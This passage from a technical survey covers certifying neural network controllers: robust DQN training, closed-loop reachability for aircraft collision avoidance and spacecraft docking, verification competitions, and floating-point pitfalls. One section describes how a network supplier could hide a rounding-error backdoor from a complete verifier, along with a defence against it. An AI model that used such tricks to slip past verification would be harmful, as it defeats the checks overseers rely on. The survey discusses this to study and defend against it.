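| Ordinary | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 | 214 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with relaxation | 46,372 | 44,960 | 3,074 | 12,324 | 81.9% |
| RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 | 25,434 | 99.4% |
| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 6,538 | 15,050 | 95.6% |
| CAR-DQN with relaxation | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 | 21,102 | 76.0% |

Training with bounds made most actions certifiable, often with little or no loss of ordinary reward. The methods rank differently depending on the measure. In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN earned the highest reward without an attack but had the smallest share of certified actions among the four methods trained with bounds, and RADIAL did better against the larger attacks. Even when every action is certified, the certificates cover only the stated epsilon. In Pong, SA-DQN with relaxation had every action certified at 1/255 and scored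 21, but a PGD attack at 5/255 reduced its score to −19.6.

Certified shares are hard to compare between papers. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported 47.5 per cent for SA-DQN with relaxation in RoadRunner, whereas Li and colleagues reported 81.9 per cent using the officially released network. The share may therefore depend on how it is measured as well as on the training. CAR-DQN's share in RoadRunner was 76.0 per cent in the main comparison and 94.7 per cent in the test of different norms.

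The attack scores at 5/255 may also overstate the robustness of some defences. RADIAL's 23,248 in RoadRunner is about three times its score in the earlier 30-step PGD test. At 1/255 the scores look more reliable, at least for SA-DQN with relaxation, since Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 without reducing its rewards further.

Using bounds in training does not necessarily make it slow. When Li and colleagues (2024) timed training on identical hardware, RADIAL took about 12 hours, CAR-DQN 14, WocaR-DQN 20 and SA-DQN 27.

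Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to simulated control tasks with continuous outputs, where the penalty limits how much an error can change the output. On a hopping robot with errors of up to 0.075, their controller trained with relaxation had an average reward of 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest of five attacks. Ordinary training gave 3,168 and 734. These controllers are not Q-networks, and their certificates bound the change in output, so they have no direct equivalent of the certified shares in the table.

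### Should the action stay the same?

SA-DQN's penalty favours the same action throughout the error set, but the best action changes near a switching point. With ε = 0.1, the penalty at 1.24 metres favours waiting at every reading up to 1.34, while the penalty at 1.30 metres favours advancing at every reading down to 1.20. No network can do both where these ranges overlap. Training can reduce the conflict by moving the switching point to distances the robot rarely visits, or by removing it. Removing it could produce a robot that always waits, which would be certified everywhere but never reach its goal. The reward-based part of the loss discourages this but may not fully prevent it. In Freeway, SA-DQN had every action certified and scored 30.0, compared with 33.9 for the ordinary network.

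Li and colleagues (2024) answer the objection with the consistency assumption, that every observation in a state's error set has the same optimal action as the state itself. If it holds, the controller that is best without an attack is also best under the strongest attack in every state, so robustness need not reduce reward. The earlier proof that such a controller may not exist relied on states that violate the assumption, and Li and colleagues argue that these states are rare.

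In the corridor, the assumption fails at every distance from 1.15 to 1.35 metres. This strip is 0.2 metres wide, exactly the width the theory predicts for one tie between actions. For a finite number of ties in *d* dimensions, the total size of the region where it fails is at most proportional to ε*ᵈ*, which is tiny when *d* is large.

But ties are rarely isolated points in more than one dimension. If the values vary continuously, the states where advancing and waiting are equally good form a boundary between two regions. In a corridor one metre wide, that boundary is a line across the floor, and the states within 0.1 metres of it cover 0.2 square metres, compared with about 0.03 around a single point. The exceptional region then shrinks in proportion to ε in any number of dimensions.

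The robot may also spend much of its time near the switching point, because the controller brings it to the distance where it stops. The forward analysis found that a robot that has not made its last advance stays between 1.1 and 1.3 metres from the obstacle, and three quarters of that interval lies within 0.1 metres of the switching point.

The assumption is more plausible for the Atari tests. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels change by far more than one brightness level, so an error of 1/255 cannot make one ball position look like another. CAR-DQN earned similar rewards with and without PGD attacks throughout training, which Li and colleagues take as support for the assumption. The assumption is less plausible for a robot's distance sensor, because the robot could really be at any of the distances in the sensor's error set.

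The 2025 paper replaces the assumption with a restricted adversary, which can show only observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. When the true value is 1.30 metres, this adversary could report 1.26 but not 1.20. The theorem therefore excludes the errors that matter most near a switching point, which a real sensor can still make.

Mistakes in this strip do little harm because the two values change gradually there, but mistakes close to a collision could be the most harmful in the corridor.

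### Certifiable scores and accurate values

Making a network easier to certify can make its values less accurate. Suppose the robot is at 1.4 metres and the network correctly values advancing at 0.8. With ε = 0.1, its estimates over the error set run from 0.6 to 1.0. CAR-DQN compares all of them with the target for 1.4 metres, because training has no access to the targets for the other distances, so it records an error of 0.2 even if every estimate is correct. Training can remove this error only by flattening the value curve, which makes the estimates wrong at other distances. Li and colleagues show that in smooth environments, using this single target changes the objective by at most an amount proportional to ε, but they warn that reducing the substitute objective too far may increase the real error.

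Smoothed controllers raise a similar problem. Designers could add noise during training, as Kumar and colleagues did, and could also train directly for a larger certified radius. At 1.4 metres with σ = 0.2, the formula in *CROP* gives a certified radius of 0.060 metres from the corridor's Q-values, before any allowance for sampling error. If the network instead gave 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, the radius would be 0.15 metres, the full distance to the switching point. Those scores pick the same actions but no longer estimate reward, so a limit on lost value computed from them would be meaningless.

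One remedy, which Fischer and colleagues tried in 2019, is to split the controller into a Q-network that learns values and a policy network that learns which action to take, and to apply robust training only to the policy network. In the results that Zhang and colleagues quote, this worked well in Freeway, scoring 32.9 without an attack and 32.5 under a four-step PGD attack. In BankHeist it scored only 239 without an attack, compared with 1,235 for SA-DQN with relaxation.

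A certified network can also remain sensitive to changes outside its error set. Korkmaz studied Atari agents in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) and, according to Li and colleagues, found that even those trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL are vulnerable along directions that do not depend on the particular policy. An attacker would not need the agent's weights to find these directions. Even an ordinary change, such as brightening a whole frame by ten levels, is ten times the certified error. Li and colleagues tested CAR-DQN on Atari only with PGD, MinBest and certificates, so their results do not show whether it has the same vulnerability.

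### How strong the training adversary should be

Training the network on attacked observations works poorly on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that attacks half of the training frames. In Pong, the resulting network scored only 10.1 without an attack and still scored −21 under PGD. In RoadRunner, it scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 under PGD.

Later methods introduce the errors gradually. Li and colleagues started with an ordinary network already trained for 6 million steps, raised epsilon from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million steps, and held it there for another half million. This schedule gives the network time to adapt, but epsilon is the same in every state at any given step.

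Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the strength of a training attack should depend on the state. In their example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, it can recover from an attack that hides almost everything. The same attack on the bridge could make the crossing impossible, and the agent would learn nothing. A weaker attack would allow the crossing but teach the agent little elsewhere.

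Their attacks must leave part of the reward achievable. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving for an action *a* in state *s* if

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^{\mathrm{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

where each Q is the value that the best controller for those conditions could achieve. If advancing is worth 0.6 without an attack and 0.1 under the strongest one, an attack with α = 0.3 must leave a value of at least 0.25. Because these values are unknown in practice, Schott and colleagues train a second network to predict the return at each attack size and use it to choose the size at each step.

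The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Leaving aside a correction term, the agent prefers a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the reward lost when there is no attack. With α = 0.3 this factor is 0.43, so the agent prefers a route that lowers ordinary reward by 0.1 if it improves the worst case by more than 0.043. In a small grid world where the attacks altered the agent's movements, the agent avoided the path to the goal when it planned for the full worst case, but reached the goal with α = 0.3.

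Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α gave controllers that were robust over a wide range of attack sizes and kept their ordinary performance. These controllers did better than those trained with one fixed attack size or with sizes drawn at random.

Training against a well-chosen adversary is not enough to make a controller certifiable. CAR-DQN trained with PGD instead of relaxation scored 33.7 in Freeway under an attack of 1/255, slightly more than the version trained with relaxation, but none of its actions could be certified. If the adversary's strength varies by state, it is also unclear which epsilon to certify after training.

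### Reachable sets in the training loss

The methods so far concern single decisions. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train a controller so that a fast method can verify its whole trajectory. Their controllers have continuous outputs, so they are not Q-networks, and the experiments assume perfect observations.

Each round of training uses CROWN to compute a box around the reachable states at every time step. The loss then penalises boxes that are far from the goal or that overlap an obstacle, and also penalises their total volume:

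$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vol}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\prod_i\left(\bar x_{t,i}-\underline x_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $\bar x_{t,i}$ and $\underline x_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower limits on state variable *i* at step *t*. Training can adjust the weights to shrink the boxes, as with Shen and Chou's later tool, but Chaudhury and colleagues use no separate reward signal.

The first test used a simulated vehicle that had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal, starting from a position known to within 0.1 in each coordinate. With a simple linear controller, the sampled trajectories avoided the obstacles, but the CROWN boxes touched one, so they did not prove that the vehicle would avoid it. With a network of three hidden layers, the vehicle reached the goal in 24 steps and the boxes stayed clear of both obstacles. As printed, the weights would reward overlap with the obstacles and penalise overlap with the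 goal. The two labels were probably swapped, so the signs are worth checking before repeating the test.

In a second test, Chaudhury and colleagues isolated the effect of the volume penalty by training two controllers, one with a penalty weight of 4 and the other with 0.05. The vehicles behaved almost identically and their sampled states covered nearly the same regions, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter for the controller with the larger weight. The comparison relies on plots and doesn't quantify the difference in volume, but it supports the idea that training can tighten a bound without changing what the system does. A verifier that needs little computation may then be enough during operation, when the obstacles or the goal can change.

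Another term in the loss encourages the boxes to stop moving. In one run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. This finite calculation therefore shows that any vehicle in the earlier box stays in it at every later step. The largest example was a quadrotor with six state variables, whose boxes avoided two obstacles over 20 steps.

The penalties do not guarantee a safe controller, because training may leave some overlap with an obstacle if doing so lowers the loss elsewhere. Proving safety requires checking the final boxes against the specification.

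For a Q-network, the reachable set also depends on which actions remain possible in each cell. The set changes abruptly when an action is ruled out, and the gradient of its volume does not show when this is about to happen. A penalty on overlapping Q-values, like RADIAL's, could provide a gradient that pushes these values apart before an action is ruled out.

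## Tool comparisons and case studies of aircraft and robot controllers

Much of the closed-loop work on controllers with discrete actions concerns aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, gives pilots advisories such as "climb" or "clear of conflict". Much of its decision logic is a table of Q-values, with an entry for each combination of state and advisory. The table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers have tried replacing it with small neural networks.

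### Networks that copy a table

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes how to train a network to reproduce a table of Q-values. Value iteration first computes the table by setting every Q-value to zero and repeatedly updating each one from the reward and the values of the possible next states. The network then learns the table by supervised learning, with a larger penalty for errors that could change which action is best.

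The trained network works like a deep Q-network, so action certificates and bounds on Q-values apply to both. Only the training differs, because the network is trained to reproduce a solution computed from a known model instead of learning from its own experience. The ACAS Xu research networks score advisories by cost, so the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

The network's estimates can also be checked against the table. On a test problem in which every step before the goal carries a penalty of 1, Julian and Kochenderfer's network chose the table's action 97.8 per cent of the time, and its values were wrong by 5.69 on average, equivalent to the penalty for nearly six steps. A bound on real reward would require a limit on the largest error, which this average does not provide.

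Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu research networks, including the "clear of conflict" property mentioned earlier. They proved many, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few. These are open-loop properties, which concern one output of the network at a time.

Sydney Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, gives another example of an open-loop property: if the intruder is above and both aircraft are flying level, the advisory should always be to descend. The closed-loop requirement is that the aircraft do not collide, which depends on a series of advisories and the pilot's response to each.

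### Reachability cell by cell

Julian and Kochenderfer used a version of the split by action described earlier for Q-networks to analyse whole encounters. They first divided the entire state space into cells. The analysis moves each reachable cell under each of its possible actions and adds every cell that the result touches to the next reachable set.

They first tried this on mountain car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. With position *p* and velocity *v*, the next state is

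$$p'=p+v,\qquad v'=v+0.0015(u+\delta)-0.0025\cos(3p)$$

where *u* is −1, 0 or 1 and δ is a disturbance. The network had five hidden layers of 30 units.

If a cell can reach itself, the analysis cannot rule out that the car stays there forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer kept dividing such cells. They ended with 341,523 cells, most densely packed where the car moves slowly or where its engine barely overcomes gravity.

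Three methods of finding the possible actions in each cell gave slightly different results. ReluVal, a verifier based on interval analysis, found 344,127 combinations of cell and action in 73 seconds. Testing 100 random points in each cell missed one of these combinations. Reluplex took 16 hours and reported three extra actions, which occur just outside the borders of their cells. Missing an action is worse than reporting extra ones because it can make the proof unsound. Fewer than 1 per cent of the cells allowed more than one action, so the points where the network switches between actions added little uncertainty.

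The reachable sets eventually shrank to the goal, which proved that the car reaches it from every starting state. The proof held for disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full force. In 10,000 simulations with a disturbance that always opposed the engine at half its force, the car still reached the goal. Between those two levels the car may well always reach the goal, but the cells were too coarse to prove it.

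#### Forty seconds before an encounter

Their second example, VerticalCAS, is a simplified system based loosely on an early ACAS X prototype. It uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs. Its inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. Checking nine advisories in each of 3.65 million cells required 32.8 million queries. Reluplex answered them in 175 hours of processor time, or about 19 milliseconds per query.

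The analysis started 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, with no advisory active, and covered every altitude and climb rate in range. It proved that the aircraft would be more than 100 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation was lost, provided that the intruder flew level and the pilot responded at once with an acceleration within set limits. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to half of gravity, the reachable set overlapped the collision zone and the proof failed.

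The proof also failed when the pilot could be up to three seconds late in following an advisory. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and VerticalCAS advises a descent, but the pilot keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above it. VerticalCAS now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the old advice to descend. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft nearly collide. Each advisory is sensible for the aircraft's position when it is issued, so checking advisories one at a time could miss this failure. Adding a rule outside the networks to prevent a second reversal restored the proof.

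Neither example included sensor errors, which could make more actions possible in each cell.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

A reachable set gives a rare pilot response the same weight as a common one. Sydney Katz, working with Julian, Kochenderfer and a fourth author, instead bounded the probability of a near collision for VerticalCAS-style networks. If *T*(*c*′|*c*, *a*) is the probability of moving from cell *c* to cell *c*′ under advisory *a*, and 𝒜(*c*′) is the set of advisories the network might give in *c*′, the bound satisfies

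$$P(c,a)=\sum_{c'}T(c'\,|\,c,a)\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}(c')}P(c',a')$$

Suppose an advisory leads to one cell with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. In the first cell, the only possible advisory has a collision probability of 0.001. In the second, the network might give either of two advisories, with collision probabilities of 0.002 and 0.05. The calculation uses the higher one, so the bound is 0.0059. If the network always gave the safer advisory in the second cell, the probability would be 0.0011. Splitting that cell could remove the overestimate, which is why Katz and her co-authors split cells during the calculation.

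Cameras make such an analysis harder, because even a small image can give the network 128 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values would never occur in practice. Katz and her co-authors studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few variables for other changes in appearance. They then joined this generator to the controller and verified the combined network, which has only a few inputs. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so they also measured how closely it could reproduce real ones. The controller outputs a steering angle, so it is not a Q-network.

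### Collisions found by searching backward

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, checked whether aircraft guided by the networks that Reluplex had made famous would collide. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, which made the number of possible inputs finite, so they could find the advisory for each input by running the networks. The search starts from collision states and works backward through the dynamics, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would give the required advisory.

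Rounding changes the controller slightly, so a collision with the rounded controller may not occur with the original. When the search could not prove safety, Bak and Tran used finer grids until they found encounters in which the original networks also led to collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate responses to advisories and an intruder that flew straight, all of which favoured the system. The faults were therefore in the networks' decisions over time, which the open-loop properties had not covered.

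The result does not contradict the proof for VerticalCAS, which gives vertical advisories, uses different networks and starts from a different set of encounters.

### Docking a spacecraft

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of proof on one simulated task, in which a small spacecraft has to dock with another. The state consists of two position and two velocity variables, and the controller outputs two thrust forces. The controller is not a Q-network, because it was trained with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly.

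Mandal and colleagues' original spacecraft controller had two layers of 256 units. Verification was slow and found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 0.7 metres from its target and moved steadily away before turning round. They then changed the design to make proofs easier. They cut the layers to 20 units, replaced smooth activation functions with ReLUs, removed two inputs and rewarded progress in Manhattan distance, the sum of the distances along the two axes. They also trained the new controller from starting positions within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

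#### Looking several steps ahead

The proof used k-induction, which starts from an arbitrary state and checks a property *k* steps later. Suppose *d* is the Manhattan distance to the target and *v* is the sum of the two speeds. For every state in a region, the verifier Marabou had to show that

$$d_k-d_0<-\varepsilon\quad\text{or}\quad v_k-v_0<-\varepsilon$$

for some *k* and a small positive ε. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by more than ε again and again. With a starting speed of 0.4 and an ε of 0.01, it would become negative after 40 such falls, which is impossible. The spacecraft must therefore move closer at some point.

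Mandal and colleagues checked positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second. They divided this range into 71 regions and proved the property in all of them, using values of *k* from 1 to 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were generally harder.

This does not prove that the spacecraft docks, because it could move closer and then drift away again. Mandal and colleagues state a second property that a proof of docking would also need, but leave proving it to future work. The argument also applies the first property repeatedly, so it holds only if the spacecraft stays within the positions and speeds they checked.

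#### Why reachable sets failed

They also tried three methods based on reachable sets. They could not find a forward sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region, and they struggled to find large enough sets of earlier states when working backward from that region.

The third method divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if the spacecraft could move between them in that direction. A proof required that no path of arrows form a loop or leave the grid. Loops kept appearing as the cells became smaller, and every cell had a path out of the grid. In one such path, the spacecraft approaches the target for three steps and then enters a cell where its velocity has the opposite sign. Each arrow shows only that the move is possible from some point in the cell, so there may be no single trajectory that follows the whole path.

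Julian and Kochenderfer encountered the same problem in mountain car and solved it by using smaller cells. Doing so takes more computation here, because halving a cell along every axis produces 16 cells when there are four state variables, compared with four cells for the two variables in mountain car.

#### A function that must keep falling

Mandal and colleagues obtained their most complete results by training a second network, *V*, along with the controller. *V* gives each state a number that must meet four conditions:

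- it is at most β in every starting state;
- it is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β;
- it falls by at least ε at each step that begins outside the goal with *V* at most β;
- it is never below γ.

A spacecraft that starts with *V* at most β can never become unsafe, because *V* would have to rise to α. It must also reach the goal within (β − γ)/ε steps, since *V* cannot keep falling. If β is 1, γ is 0 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 100 steps. Marabou checks the conditions, and any counterexamples are added to the training data. This gave proofs of docking and of a distance-dependent speed limit. Each condition concerns at most one step, so the proof does not accumulate increasingly loose sets.

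### Choosing among navigation policies

Amir and colleagues, in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2023), used verification to choose between trained controllers for a robot that had to reach a target without a map. They trained the controllers with several learning methods, including double deep Q-learning, so some were deep Q-networks.

Amir and colleagues used a verifier to search for inputs on which a policy would make the robot collide, repeat the same turns forever or take needlessly long routes. They discarded policies with these faults and confirmed that the faults occurred on a real robot. Screening policies this way requires much less than a full safety proof, but a robot whose policy passes could still collide in a way that the listed properties do not cover.

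### What closed-loop tools can solve

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on the same hardware, using 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. The table shows results for three of the tools, with times in seconds.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
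|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Unsolved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | Unsolved | No result | Unsolved |

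The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor in half a minute but failed on docking, which has a third as many variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this failure to the docking problem's nonlinear speed limit. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the starting range of each uncertain variable was reduced from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

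Frequent control steps also make verification harder. A pole-balancing benchmark runs its controller every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA verified it only for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as specified, and no other tool verified it at all.

The two navigation controllers have the same layout and task, so comparing them shows the effect of training. Training the robust controller on sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one.

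None of the benchmark networks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The pedestrian Q-network, with 128 hidden units, would be well within those limits, but a network that plays Atari from pixels would not.

#### The benchmark with discrete actions

VerticalCAS is the benchmark in which the controller picks from a list of actions. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses at each step. CORA and JuliaReach don't directly support such a system, so their teams wrote special algorithms for it. CROWN-Reach's team used bounds on the network's outputs to check that only one advisory was possible at each step.

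All three teams simplified the pilot model by fixing the acceleration at the middle of the permitted values. The CORA and CROWN-Reach teams also considered the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

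The tools agreed on every case they shared and took less than half a second each. But even the result in the top row does not prove the full requirement, which covers every sequence of accelerations. A pilot who responds differently at one step can reach a state in which the network gives a different advisory. With up to three accelerations to choose from at each of ten steps, there are as many as 59,049 sequences.

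Some violations are also unavoidable, so they do not show a fault in the networks. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up at a third of gravity, the strongest acceleration allowed, the separation after two seconds is 99.5 feet, so no advisory could meet the requirement. The same is true for a descent at 28.5 feet per second. A violation is also not yet a near collision, because the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends.

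#### When tools disagree

The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation on the single pendulum benchmark, where the other three tools proved that the requirement holds. Both results can be correct, because immrax assumes that the controller updates continuously instead of at fixed intervals and so analyses a slightly different system.

A second disagreement is harder to interpret. For a benchmark on controlling a spacecraft's orientation, the results table lists immrax as finding a violation, but the accompanying text says it verified the benchmark. The task description is also confusing, since it lists an unsafe set to avoid, but the stated task is to show that the specification does not hold.

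### What single-network tools can solve

VNN-COMP, a competition for verifying neural networks in isolation, covers much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The largest network has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for each ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN came first among the tools.

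The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties are still in the competition, as 186 open-loop problems. The problems have a combined time limit of six hours, an average of about two minutes each.

Some other benchmarks use a single-network tool to prove properties of a controller's behavior over time. One of them, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a controlled quadrotor and uses a function that must decrease at each step, much like *V* in the docking study. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network so that one verification problem contains both the controller and the dynamics. The proof then applies to that approximation of the dynamics.

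#### Deciding which tool is right

The organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that violates the property. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but a false claim of proof is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. The developer of SobolBox, one of the entries, warns that the tool's claims of proof are unsound because they rely on sampling.

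Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, one for the exact property and the other for the relaxed version. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the stated limits exactly. If its output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still received full points, but the result did not count against a tool that claimed a proof. For a Q-network, such a case would be a near tie between two actions.

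### How far the case studies generalise

The case studies show that some closed-loop proofs are feasible and that verification can find important faults. They are much weaker evidence about how often certification would succeed on controllers outside these studies, because researchers selected or adapted many of the problems.

To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to fix a method and its settings in advance and apply them to a varied sample of controllers. Mandal and colleagues instead redesigned and retrained their controller after the first proofs failed. The CORA team adjusted its settings for every ARCH-COMP benchmark, and the reported times do not include that work. In VNN-COMP, the proposers of one image benchmark removed the examples that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes the rest harder than a random sample. Amir and colleagues came closer to a fair test by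 checking a pool of policies, but all the policies were for the same navigation task.

None of these studies reports a certified controller in regular service. The ACAS Xu networks are research prototypes, VerticalCAS is a simplified example, and the docking spacecraft exists only in simulation. Amir and colleagues' navigation policies and Shen and Chou's planner ran on real robots, but only in experiments. In aviation, "certification" also means approval by a regulator, which requires evidence about the whole aircraft system and could include a proof about a network. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark on predicting when aircraft components will wear out, cites the need for this approval as a reason for its interest in verification.

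## Cases in which certificates fail or mislead

The corridor proofs assume exact arithmetic, sensor errors below a known limit and an advance of exactly 0.3 metres. Proofs that treat Q-values as rewards also assume that the network learned them correctly. If one of these assumptions is false, a proof that relies on it may be mathematically correct but does not apply to the actual robot.

### Rounding errors

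Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation. Single-precision numbers keep about seven significant digits and double-precision numbers about sixteen. Rounding depends on the order of the operations, so a verifier and the network it checks can get slightly different results from the same weights and inputs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs on which floating-point error breaks a proof. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on image classifiers, which choose the highest of several scores as a Q-network does. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted perturbation would change the network's answer. Then they took the most damaging permitted version of the image and altered its pixels in many random steps, each at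 most 0.0000002 of the brightness range.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* tested 64 images with five implementations of the network, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, it found an image within the permitted perturbation that changed the network's classification, although the verifier MIPVerify had certified that no such image existed. Of those 82 cases, 32 came from one implementation, which used a convolution algorithm that is faster but makes larger rounding errors.

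With ε = 0.1, the corridor network's certificate for advancing has zero margin at a reading of 1.35 metres, and the margin grows by 2 for each metre beyond that. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032, which corresponds to 0.16 millimetres in the corridor. Ordinary noise will rarely put a reading in such a narrow range, but an adversary could aim for it. Choosing the wrong action this close to a tie loses almost no value, but it can still invalidate a reachable set that was computed without that action.

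Loose bounds prevent some false certificates by accident. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so it issued no false certificates for those. Jia and Rinard then built a network to defeat CROWN. Verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always active, which changes the rounding. In exact arithmetic, one unit in the constructed network would stay just short of activation, but rounding in the running network activated it and changed the answer.

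Someone who supplies a network for approval can hide a backdoor from the verifier by exploiting rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) added a unit to a digit classifier that sums 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. In that order the total is 1. If the 1 is added before the large numbers cancel, double precision rounds it away and the total is 0. The unit acted as a switch that worked in the running network, but MIPVerify treated it as permanently off. Slightly brightening the top-left pixel activated the switch and shifted every predicted digit by one. MIPVerify reported that permitted changes to the input could cause a wrong answer on 4.38 per cent of test images, the same as without the switch, when the correct figure was 100 per cent.

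A Q-network could contain a similar switch between two actions. Zombori and colleagues' defence randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion, so the two large numbers no longer cancel. The switch then either stays off permanently or keeps working in a form that the verifier can detect, each with a probability of about one half. When it kept working, MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3 per cent of the test images. Zombori and colleagues suggest approving the altered network instead of the original, but they expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

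### The cost of sound arithmetic

A common shortcut is to verify a slightly larger ε than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor. They describe three sound alternatives:

- Exact fractions remove rounding from the verifier, but they are probably too slow, and the running network still rounds.
- Directed rounding rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It is more practical, but the limits must also cover the way the deployed network does its sums.
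- Quantisation restricts weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding the output to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

A worst-case limit on the rounding error in one sum is easy to calculate. For *k* terms, the error is at most about *ku* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error of one operation. In single precision *u* is 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the limit is about 4 parts in a million of that sum for a unit with 64 inputs and 0.17 per cent for one connected to all 28,224 Atari pixels. If both the terms and the running total are kept in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that some accelerators use, the limit for 64 inputs is about a third, which is too large to be useful.

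Real errors are usually much smaller than the worst case because many of them cancel. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a method for checking neural network results across different devices, reports that observed differences are often orders of magnitude below the worst case. It calculates error limits for each operation separately and describes carrying them through a whole deep network as impractical.

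Even carefully computed intervals can be wrong if the verifier adds numbers in a different order from the network. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) give a double-precision example. Adding 1 + 1 first and then 2⁵³ gives exactly 2⁵³ + 2, so a verifier using that order returns an interval containing only that number. A network that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. The slides announce two verifiers that allow for such reordering. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also address floating-point networks.

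### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also contain bugs. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists requires a longer record, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes as a tree. Each branch fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive, and each leaf has a list of multipliers that combine the remaining constraints into an obvious contradiction.

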